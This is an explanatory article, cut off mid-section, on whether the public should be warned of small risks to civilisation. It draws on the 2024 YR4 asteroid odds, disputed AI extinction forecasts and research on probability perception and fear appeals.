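# Should the Public Be Told of Small Risks to Civilisation? Warning, Fear and the Will to Act

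## What does it mean to warn the public of a small chance of catastrophe?

A civilisational risk is a possible event that would kill most people, end organised society for good, or cause human extinction. Large-scale nuclear war is the best-known candidate. Researchers also list extreme climate change, pandemics, a large asteroid impact, and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Most of these dangers probably have a small chance of occurring in any given year, and specialists often disagree about how small.

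People have long disagreed about whether the public should hear about such dangers, first over nuclear weapons during the Cold War and later over climate change. The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that other prominent researchers stood by him. Critics called the post irresponsible, the number meaningless, or both.

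### Measured odds and judged odds

Some small probabilities come from measurement. In late 2024 a survey telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a slight chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. At 130 to 300 feet across it was far too small to threaten civilisation, but astronomers would track a larger one in the same way. They measure the asteroid's position night after night and work out which orbits fit the measurements. From those orbits they calculate the region of space where it could be on the day. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that the Earth takes up.

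Each new observation shrinks the region where the asteroid might pass. As long as the Earth stays inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the probability of impact rises although nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once the Earth falls outside, the probability drops sharply. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records that the probability rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest figure NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, then fell to 1.5% a day later, 0.28% after one more night, and soon afterwards 0.004%. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when NASA (2026) ruled that out too after two more observations by the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA explained that the orbit had not changed and only the knowledge of it had improved.

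Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth by measuring its orbit, but there is no comparable measurement for AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), point out that a forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a trusted theory, or guess. Asteroid specialists can count and calculate, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer how often large ones occur from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. AI forecasters have no set of past catastrophes to count and no theory good enough to calculate from, so they have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%,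 and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records on other questions was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

Some small probabilities of catastrophe are contested, meaning that informed people differ widely on them and no record of past cases can settle the matter. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found this split over loss of control of AI, which some experts think could end in human extinction and others find implausible. They traced it to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. The risk from nuclear war is only partly contested, since we know a good deal from physics about what the weapons would do but very little about whether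 a leader will launch them.

NASA's peak figure for the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the AI experts' median are nearly the same, at about three per cent. A listener who hears "three per cent" in both cases cannot tell that NASA's figure came from a calculation that another clear night of observations would improve, while the AI figure is the median of a range of opinions that months of argument did not narrow.

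### Answering, publicising, frightening

Warning the public of a danger can mean answering truthfully when somebody asks about it, publicising it to people who have not asked, or trying to frighten people into doing something. The third uses what psychologists call a fear appeal, a message that describes a danger in order to make people take a recommended action.

A dispute over a particle collider shows how scientists can fail in the basic duty to answer the public's questions. Around 1999 some people worried that experiments at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States might destroy the Earth. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent complained that widely reported reassurances to the public relied on a gravely flawed risk estimate. The physicists responsible later revised their paper, adequately in Kent's view, but as far as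 he knew the laboratory made no effort to bring the revised case to the press. The public was owed a sound answer, and giving one didn't require alarming anyone.

NASA and the International Asteroid Warning Network publicised the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 without trying to scare anyone. NASA kept its current odds of an impact on a public web page as they rose and fell, and the network issued its first ever threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. American schools, by contrast, deliberately used fear when they showed car-crash films to learner drivers. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) thinks that those films worked to some extent, by scaring pupils rather than teaching them statistics. Sandman has spent four decades helping clients to make people more upset about some risks and less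 upset about others. He accepts that one could defend a stricter ethic that allows only neutral information, but he does not share it.

Objections to one of these acts often don't apply to the others. If frightening messages left people passive, that would be a good reason not to make a frightening film about nuclear war, but it would not entitle a scientist who believes the danger is 3% to tell a reporter that it is zero. Similarly, a duty not to mislead people who ask does not create a duty to buy advertising.

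The argument over Hubinger's post confused these things. In the sentences the press quoted, he volunteered an opinion but recommended no action, which makes them publicity and not a fear appeal. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, nevertheless endorsed a fellow technologist's complaint that it is irresponsible to spread fear in this way. Gold's own complaint was that a stated probability implies expertise, but no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise objected that the 10% sounds scientific. If this objection is right, it would apply equally had Hubinger privately given the figure to one person who asked for it. It concerns how to state an uncertain belief and doesn't settle whether to state it.

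Publicising a risk and frightening people about it are hard to tell apart in practice. They differ in the speaker's aim, which the audience cannot see, and even a plain statement of fact may terrify someone.

### Expected harm

Why trouble anybody with a chance of one in a thousand? The usual answer appeals to expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that kills all 8.3 billion people alive:

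0.001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300,000

The expected toll is 8.3 million deaths. This is an average over the possibilities, not a forecast, because in this example either everybody dies or nobody does. The average is useful for comparing precautions. A measure that cut the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would save 4.15 million lives in expectation, so it could be worth a great deal of money even though it would almost certainly make no visible difference. These figures leave out everyone who would have been born later if not for the extinction.

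People can react differently to two risks with the same expected death toll. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both average 50 expected deaths a year, yet people tend to accept the scattered deaths and reject the threat to the neighbourhood. This example does not cover how people respond to much smaller chances.

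The larger problem is that the product can be no better than the probability that goes into it, as the figure of one in a thousand shows. In 2016 *The Atlantic* told its readers that an extinction event was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill the typical person. Crashes kill about one person in 9,395 each year, or roughly 0.01%. For extinction, the magazine relied on a report by a group called the Global Priorities Project, which gave a yearly chance of 0.1%. As Sandman recounts, the group had taken that number from the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. The Stern Review had only assumed the number, for a modelling exercise about how much weight to give to future generations, so there was no estimate to compare with the crash figure. The group published a correction and the magazine amended its article. Sandman thought the group's underlying point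 survived, since people take precautions against unlikely car crashes and might sensibly do the same against unlikely catastrophes.

### How unlikely must a disaster be before anyone may ignore it?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposed a rule for public debate based on the idea of expected harm: the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it must be before one can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed talk of AI doomsday as "fearmongering". An earlier version, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), had urged the journal to reconsider.

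Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. An emergency department tests many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one patient with a failing heart is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that those who want to dismiss a danger to the whole species bear a much heavier burden of proof, even if there are distinguished scientists on both sides.

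Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at around 1 in 100. Price concedes that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because the Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about and there were institutions whose job was to listen to them. AI had no such institutions when he wrote.

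How low should the bar go? Price gives no formula, but the natural one is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability, *H* the number of deaths, and *T* the largest expected toll that one is prepared to disregard. Then one may ignore the danger only if *p* is smaller than *T* ÷ *H*. NASA's target, 1 in 100,000 with seven people aboard, implies an expected toll of 0.00007 deaths per launch. Hold *T* at that level, put 8.3 billion people aboard, and the permitted probability falls to about 1 in 119 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology is as safe as that. Price himself stops far short of it and suggests commercial aviation, with something like one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for AI. (Even that would leave an expected toll of 830 deaths, and it is unclear whether a limit per flight should become a limit per year, per AI system or for all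 time.)

One objection to weighing risks by their expected harm is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause an enormous disaster by magic if you refuse. You hardly believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a disaster so large that the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can command attention by inventing a large enough disaster, and no risky project, such as a shuttle launch, could ever go ahead.

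Price calls this a reasonable point and makes two replies. The first is that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would rule out the stranger. The second is that the objection has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. The first reply seems sound as far as it goes. The second is weaker than it looks, because it rests on claimed probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that claiming a probability gives it any authority. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would rightly ask for the evidence.

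Price's rule also falls short of requiring a public warning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, hold that when a risk threatens a great many lives it is "morally imperative to examine the risk in some detail", not least because the calculation behind a reassuringly small number may be wrong. But a government could examine a danger thoroughly and tell nobody. The rule does forbid influential people from assuring the public, without very strong grounds, that there is nothing to worry about, so it supports honest answers more directly than it supports warning campaigns.

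### Who thinks the chance is small?

Calling the chance of catastrophe "small" already takes a side, and some of the people who give warnings would reject the word. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over ten times the risk that NASA's engineers saw in a shuttle launch, and some people who work full time on these dangers put the risk above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, a much lower threshold than civilisational risk as defined here. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Pascal's mugging is not a relevant objection for someone who believes the higher numbers, because the case for speaking up doesn't then depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Someone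 who believes the risk is 0.1% or less, however, is being asked to worry about something very unlikely.

### The case for telling people, and the case against

Those who favour telling the public argue that everyone whose life is at stake has a claim to know about the danger. They add that the measures most likely to reduce it, such as treaties, regulation and public spending, need political support, which people will not give to a cause they have never heard of. In their view, the drawbacks of a warning are very small compared with an expected death toll in the millions. They also object that if the public is not told, the decision is left to a few insiders, some of whom profit from the activities that create the danger.

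Opponents doubt that alarm produces anything useful. One person can do little about a nuclear war, and Sandman observes that people who think nothing can be done slide into fatalism and paralysis, after which stressing how serious the danger is does not help. Frightened people may also back rash or oppressive measures. And most honest warnings of unlikely events will turn out to be false alarms, in the sense that no disaster follows, whether because the warning was wrong, the event was unlikely or somebody prevented it. Even if NASA's 3.1% was exactly right on the evidence of that day, about 97 in every 100 such warnings would come to nothing, and opponents fear that people will have stopped listening by the time a disaster does follow.

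## Do people take in a small probability of a vast harm?

Under the argument from expected harm, a 1% chance of disaster is ten times as bad as a 0.1% chance of the same disaster. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people respond to probabilities in roughly this way, mostly with small sums of money, imagined electric shocks and flood insurance, and have found that people generally don't. They tend either to dismiss a small probability of harm or to worry about it a great deal, and the way a speaker describes the danger can shift them from one reaction to the other.

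### Nothing, or far too much

Insurance is a convenient test because one can compare what people pay with the expected loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money to insure against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids came close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was four cents. There the bids split between people who offered nothing and people who offered much more than four cents. They then raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds so that people could learn from experience, but the split persisted.

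Averages are misleading when opinion divides like this. If half the bidders offer nothing and the other half offer 80 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40, the average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss, though nobody bid that amount. Similarly, when a poll finds the public "moderately concerned" about an unlikely catastrophe, that result may be an average of answers from people who have dismissed it and people who are very worried.

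*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a later experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters gave only a vague probability, fewer people would pay nothing, and the rest would pay more. People may therefore worry more about a risk when its probability is disputed than when it is agreed.

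In a farm-management game described in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978), players insured less often against an unlikely, huge loss than against a likelier, smaller one. They could insure against five natural hazards at $500 each. Every hazard had the same expected loss, $495, so the five policies were equally good value. Yet 73% of players insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980, and only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm.

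Slovic and colleagues think there is some sense in this, because people can only worry about so many things and can most obviously drop dangers with a probability near zero, such as falling lifts and bursting dams. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts in *Probability Neglect* that one person may reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but says a regulator responsible for 200 million people should not, since that risk implies 400 deaths. This distinction between individual and regulator is harder to maintain for a civilisational risk. Everybody faces the same event, so someone who treats a 0.1% chance of extinction as zero for themselves also treats it as zero for everyone else.

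### When the picture drowns out the odds

Sunstein is more concerned with the opposite error, which he calls "probability neglect". When a bad outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and largely ignore how likely it is. His clearest example is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so making it 99 times as likely raised the amount people would pay by less than half.

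That result should be treated with some caution. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Among the original 40 participants, 70% preferred the kiss when either prize was only a 1% chance, and 35% when it was certain, as if the odds mattered less for the more exciting prize. Among 7,218 new participants, the figures were 47% and 51%, a slight difference in the opposite direction. Klein's team did not repeat the shock experiment, so its finding may still hold, but both experiments were meant to support the same theory.

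In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, raising the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 increased the average payment by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the increase was 81%, from about $133 to $241. The smaller increase fits his prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer result was that a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the payment overall, even among people used to numbers.

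Other studies in Sunstein's survey suggest that the type of danger can matter more than its size. Sandman and his colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that tends not to. The difference in outrage affected people's reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect of outrage only slightly.

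People who react strongly to a tiny stated probability may not believe it. Slovic and colleagues suspected that critics of nuclear power were worried because they believed a reactor accident was quite likely. Sunstein admits that it is often hard in practice to tell someone who ignores the odds from someone who thinks the odds are worse than stated. He also concedes that when nobody can assign a probability, people might do well to focus on the worst case. His charge of irrationality therefore applies better to people who fear an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have measured than to people who fear a risk whose probability is contested.

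A worried person can still choose sensibly. Sunstein cites an experiment on risky investments in which the chance of a loss affected how much people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they felt.

Sunstein suggests that people sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe", so that a risk is either "off-screen" or "on-screen", which would explain both the indifference and the alarm. If he is right, a warning is unlikely to produce concern in proportion to the odds. People will mostly either disregard the risk or treat it as a serious threat. Reassurance can also cause alarm. Studies have found that people grow more concerned when they discuss an unlikely danger, even if most of the discussion consists of credible statements that it is very unlikely.

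### One trip or forty thousand

A speaker can make the same danger look large or small by choosing the period over which the risk is stated. In the 1970s Slovic and colleagues were trying to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Few people worry much about odds like that. But over 40,000 trips, or 800 a year for 50 years, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1% and the chance of a disabling injury about 33%.

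The calculation runs through the chance of escaping. If the probability of harm in one period is *p*, the probability of getting through it safely is 1 − *p*, and the probability of getting through *n* periods in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one disaster. For a yearly risk of 0.1%, the figure that the Stern Review assumed for extinction, a life of 70 years gives:

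1 − (0.999)⁷⁰ = 1 − 0.932 = 0.068

If a risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is equivalent to nearly 7%, or about 1 in 15, over a lifetime, and to about 1 in 365,000 on any given day. Neither assumption is safe for something like nuclear war, where the danger presumably rises in a crisis.

Published forecasts also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if spread evenly. The AI experts' median forecast in late 2022, 3% by 2100, is about 0.04% a year. A listener who compares "10%" with "3%" would think the first forecast about three times as alarming, but its yearly risk is more than 25 times as high.

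Slovic and colleagues told one group of participants, mostly students, the risk of driving per trip and another group the risk over 40,000 trips, or a lifetime of driving. In the per-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. But the experiment had only 79 participants, and the researchers also told the per-trip group that belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that they were "quite important", so it can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice.

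Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, followed this up by testing prototype radio and television messages on 285 people. In the messages, an announcer warned that one listener in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. Of those who had the most exposure to the messages, 31% later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 6% of those who received no message and 14% of those who watched a film about drunk driving that never mentioned belts. The researchers also observed participants' belt use, which rose dramatically during the study, but they couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message.

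Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) provide better evidence in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*. They gave participants $95 and a choice between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. One participant in a hundred played for real money. Half of the 1,076 participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% per round. The others read only that the chance of at least one loss over 30 rounds was 26%, which is the same risk. In the first round, about 58% of those shown the 1% figure chose the small certain loss, compared with about 70% of those shown the 26% figure. When the researchers presented the choice as flood insurance, the gap was 15 percentage points. It lasted through 15 rounds in which people saw after each decision whether a flood had occurred.

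Among people in flood-prone areas, however, the gap shrank to about six points. They were already keener on insurance, so there were fewer people left to persuade. Chaudhry and colleagues also found that people were less sensitive to the size of the probability when the period was longer. Quoting the risk over a century might therefore have less effect than one would expect from the larger number.

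### Does a larger death toll count for more?

People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the size of the harm, which is the other half of the expected-harm calculation. Slovic later argued that emotional response grows much more slowly than the number of victims, which he calls psychic numbing. One death may be shocking, but hardly anyone feels the difference between 87 deaths and 88. If he is right, a warning that billions would die may move people only slightly more than a warning that millions would.

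Human extinction is the extreme case, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied how people judge it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They first asked 183 Americans how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented. The average answer was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers next asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and 100% dead. Parfit thought the second difference far greater, because survivors can rebuild, while extinction also destroys humanity's whole future. Schubert and colleagues describe people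 who give his answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Most people did not give that answer. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to altered versions of the question, and some of these versions changed people's answers a great deal.

| What participants considered | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
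| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in a different order. Every change from the first row was statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Oxford students resembled the public: 37% found extinction uniquely bad when asked the plain question, and 77% did in the version with the better future. Among people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

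Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget the long term. When they replaced human deaths with zebra deaths or sterility, there was less suffering to focus on, and more people noticed what else would be lost. This explanation is plausible, but only participants given the reminder were told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. Some of the others may have thought that such a world had no future worth counting.

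The majority answer fits psychic numbing, but it also fits simply counting deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.6 billion, and extinction kills the remaining 1.7 billion. Anyone who cares only about the number of deaths should therefore find the first step worse. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether it is a harm that people who would have been born never are, and philosophers disagree about that. In a warning, the word "extinction" alone does not make most people think about the distant future, though a few sentences about that future can. The experiment gave no probabilities for the outcomes, so it cannot show how people would weigh the loss of that future if it were unlikely.

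### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

In early 2025 the public followed from week to week the published chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. It passed 1% in late January, peaked three weeks later and then fell almost to zero within days. The European Space Agency's own calculation put the peak at 2.8%, slightly below NASA's 3.1% (ESA, 2025).

A simplified example shows why the estimated chance of a hit rose and then suddenly fell. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. More observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. After another night's observations, the line stops short of the Earth, and the chance drops to practically zero. ESA told the public at the peak that the rise was expected.

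Astronomers base each figure on everything they know that day, so a rise from 1% to 2.3% to 3.1% carries no further information. Someone who sees those figures will naturally misread the trend and expect 5% next.

Astronomers use the Torino Scale, devised by Richard Binzel, to tell the public how seriously to take such numbers. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the size of the object. Almost every object astronomers track stays at 0. According to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier images of the asteroid, only two objects had risen above 1 before 2024, both briefly. 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on 27 January 2025.

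Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. NASA says that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0, but that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was. At level 2, NASA says there is "no cause for public attention or public concern", so the official advice also has a threshold, which the asteroid crossed.

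Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* reports that an International Astronomical Union working group revised the wording after complaints that withdrawn warnings had damaged NASA's credibility. The group wanted to make clear that most such alerts are eventually downgraded to zero.

The press mostly reported the odds accurately but tended to describe the danger in vivid terms. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* gave NASA's figures and put the asteroid in the "city killer" category. ESA said more cautiously that an object of this size could severely damage a local region. Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Riskiest Asteroid Ever' Is No Longer a Threat* reported the good news, but 2024 YR4 had been the "riskiest" only in its probability of impact. The much larger asteroid Apophis had a 2.7% chance of impact in 2004 and reached level 4 on the Torino Scale, one level higher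 than 2024 YR4 ever did.

There is less evidence of how ordinary people reacted. Readers who commented on ESA's announcement of the peak asked whether the area at risk had changed, what an impact would do to the Moon, and whether a spacecraft could push the asteroid off course. One amateur astronomer pointed out that there would be time to evacuate. The commenters seem to have been curious and fairly calm, but people who comment on a space agency's blog are not typical of the public.

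On 25 February, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put the probability of impact at 0.001% and the asteroid back at level 0 on the Torino scale. In *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*, Binzel told Space.com that low ratings on his scale would probably become common and were "not particularly newsworthy".

The public faced odds of an impact above 1% for little more than three weeks, but it could have been much longer. NASA expected the asteroid to be too faint to observe after April 2025 until around June 2028. If an impact had still been possible when the asteroid faded from view, a probability of a few per cent might have stood for three years, with very little anyone could do to refine the estimate.

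## Does frightening people make them act?

People who favour frightening messages expect the audience to take precautions, while opponents expect it to stop paying attention. Psychologists have tested both expectations since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, cancer, sexually transmitted diseases and dangerous driving. They have found that the messages have a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they also persuade people that the recommended action would work. But hardly any of the experiments involved a danger like nuclear war, and institutions disagree about using fear even for ordinary health risks. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American campaign group, thinks it doesn't work.

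### How fear could lead to action or to denial

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against frightening topics. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that some stop paying attention, some turn on the speaker, and others forget the message, lose interest in it or play down the danger. Janis and others concluded that there must be a best amount of fear, since too little would not motivate anyone and too much would set off these defences.

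In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory, which is mainly about what people believe once they have heard of a danger. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer security warnings, sets out the steps. A smoker who sees a warning about lung cancer first appraises the threat by considering how bad the disease would be and how likely they are to get it. If the answers, together with the fear they cause, outweigh the rewards of smoking, the smoker then appraises ways of coping. This involves two beliefs, that quitting would reduce the danger, which psychologists call response efficacy, and that the smoker is able to quit, which they call self-efficacy. Smokers will be motivated to quit only if these two beliefs outweigh the drawbacks of quitting, such as withdrawal.

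Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built on this in 1992 with the extended parallel process model, which also explains what happens when people conclude, in the second appraisal, that they cannot reduce the threat. A person who sees little threat has no reason to think further about the message. A person who sees a serious threat and believes that something can be done engages in "danger control", dealing with the danger itself. If they see no way to reduce the threat, they engage in "fear control", dealing with the unpleasant feeling instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists looking for information and deciding to get vaccinated as examples of danger control, and avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the risk as examples of fear control.

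Under Witte's model, the same fear can produce either reaction, depending on whether people believe they can do something effective about the threat. A more frightening message should therefore help when the audience is hopeful, but could do harm when people feel hopeless. Sandman's warning about fatalism rests on much the same idea.

Researchers have tested a strong and a weak version of this prediction. In the strong version, a frightening message that gives people no sense of efficacy makes them less willing to act than if they had never seen it. In the weak version, the message is only less effective or has no effect. The difference matters for public warnings because a speaker who can't offer a remedy would do harm if the strong version is true, but at worst waste effort if the weak one is.

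### The average effect of a frightening message

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined decades of experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of many studies. It included 127 of the 430 reports considered, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder message, a neutral one or nothing. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and the meta-analysis averaged whichever of these were available into one score per sample.

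The average effect size, *d*, was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation indicates how widely individuals differ from one another). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

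For a yes-or-no action, one can reverse the formula that the researchers used to convert odds into effect sizes:

exp(0.29 × 1.81) = 1.69

The message multiplies the odds of acting by 1.69. Suppose that 20 people in 100 would have acted anyway, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The message raises the odds to 0.42, or about 30 people in 100, so ten more people act and 70 still don't. This probably overstates the effect on action, because the average includes many studies that measured only attitudes or intentions.

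Messages with an efficacy statement, which assures the audience that they can carry out the recommended action or that it will work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. In the example above, 35 people would act with such a statement and 27 without it. Messages that asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, also averaged 0.43, while those that asked for repeated effort, such as regular exercise, averaged 0.21. Effects were slightly larger in samples with more women.

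Telling people that they were personally at risk also helped. In one experiment, some women were told that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer, while others were told this and also, "You also run that risk!" Messages that stressed both the severity of a danger and the audience's own risk had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only severity.

More fear did not seem to help beyond a certain point. Only 21 samples allowed a comparison between very frightening and moderately frightening messages, and the average difference was −0.05. The confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so this is weak evidence either way. It does not support the old idea that strong fear works less well than moderate fear, but it is too imprecise to rule it out.

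### Do frightening messages backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the strong version of the prediction. Messages without efficacy statements had a weaker effect, but it was still positive, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.29. The researchers also found no other type of message, action or audience for which fear reliably made things worse. The closest case was a set of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect there was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero.

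Some people may still react badly. The results varied far more from sample to sample than chance would explain, and some were strongly negative. When researchers tried to frighten two small samples of women into following a diet, those who saw the more frightening message did about one standard deviation worse. *Misinformation lingers in memory* mentions an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. With hundreds of experiments, many of them small, some negative results will occur by chance, but a message can also put off a particular audience without this showing in the average.

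### Six stricter experiments

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a less favourable conclusion two years earlier in *Threatening communication*. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did rather than what they thought or intended, which left six studies.

Such an experiment needs four groups. Imagine four leaflets about smoking:

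| | No help with quitting | Convincing help with quitting |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild about the danger** | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
| **Frightening about the danger** | Leaflet C | Leaflet D |

Across the six studies, fear had no effect on its own (A compared with C), but it had an effect of 0.31 on people who had also received help (B compared with D). Help with quitting made no difference between A and B, but it had an effect of 0.71 between C and D.

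Going by this paper's results, leaflet D should work better than all the others, and advice should make no difference to people who aren't worried. The results therefore don't support leaving fear out, though opponents of fear appeals often cite the paper. Peters and colleagues themselves recommended using threats only after a pilot study has shown that a campaign raises efficacy.

The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions about what fear does without efficacy, largely because they used different rules for including studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that didn't. But people who read no such statement may still believe that they can protect themselves and that doing so will work. Someone who sees a film about car crashes already knows how to fasten a seat belt and probably believes that belts save lives. Experimenters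 who vary efficacy often create the low-efficacy condition by telling people that the recommended action is difficult or unreliable, which is a much harsher test.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' own data include experiments of this sort, and they filed the discouraging messages together with those that were silent about efficacy. These are some of the results:

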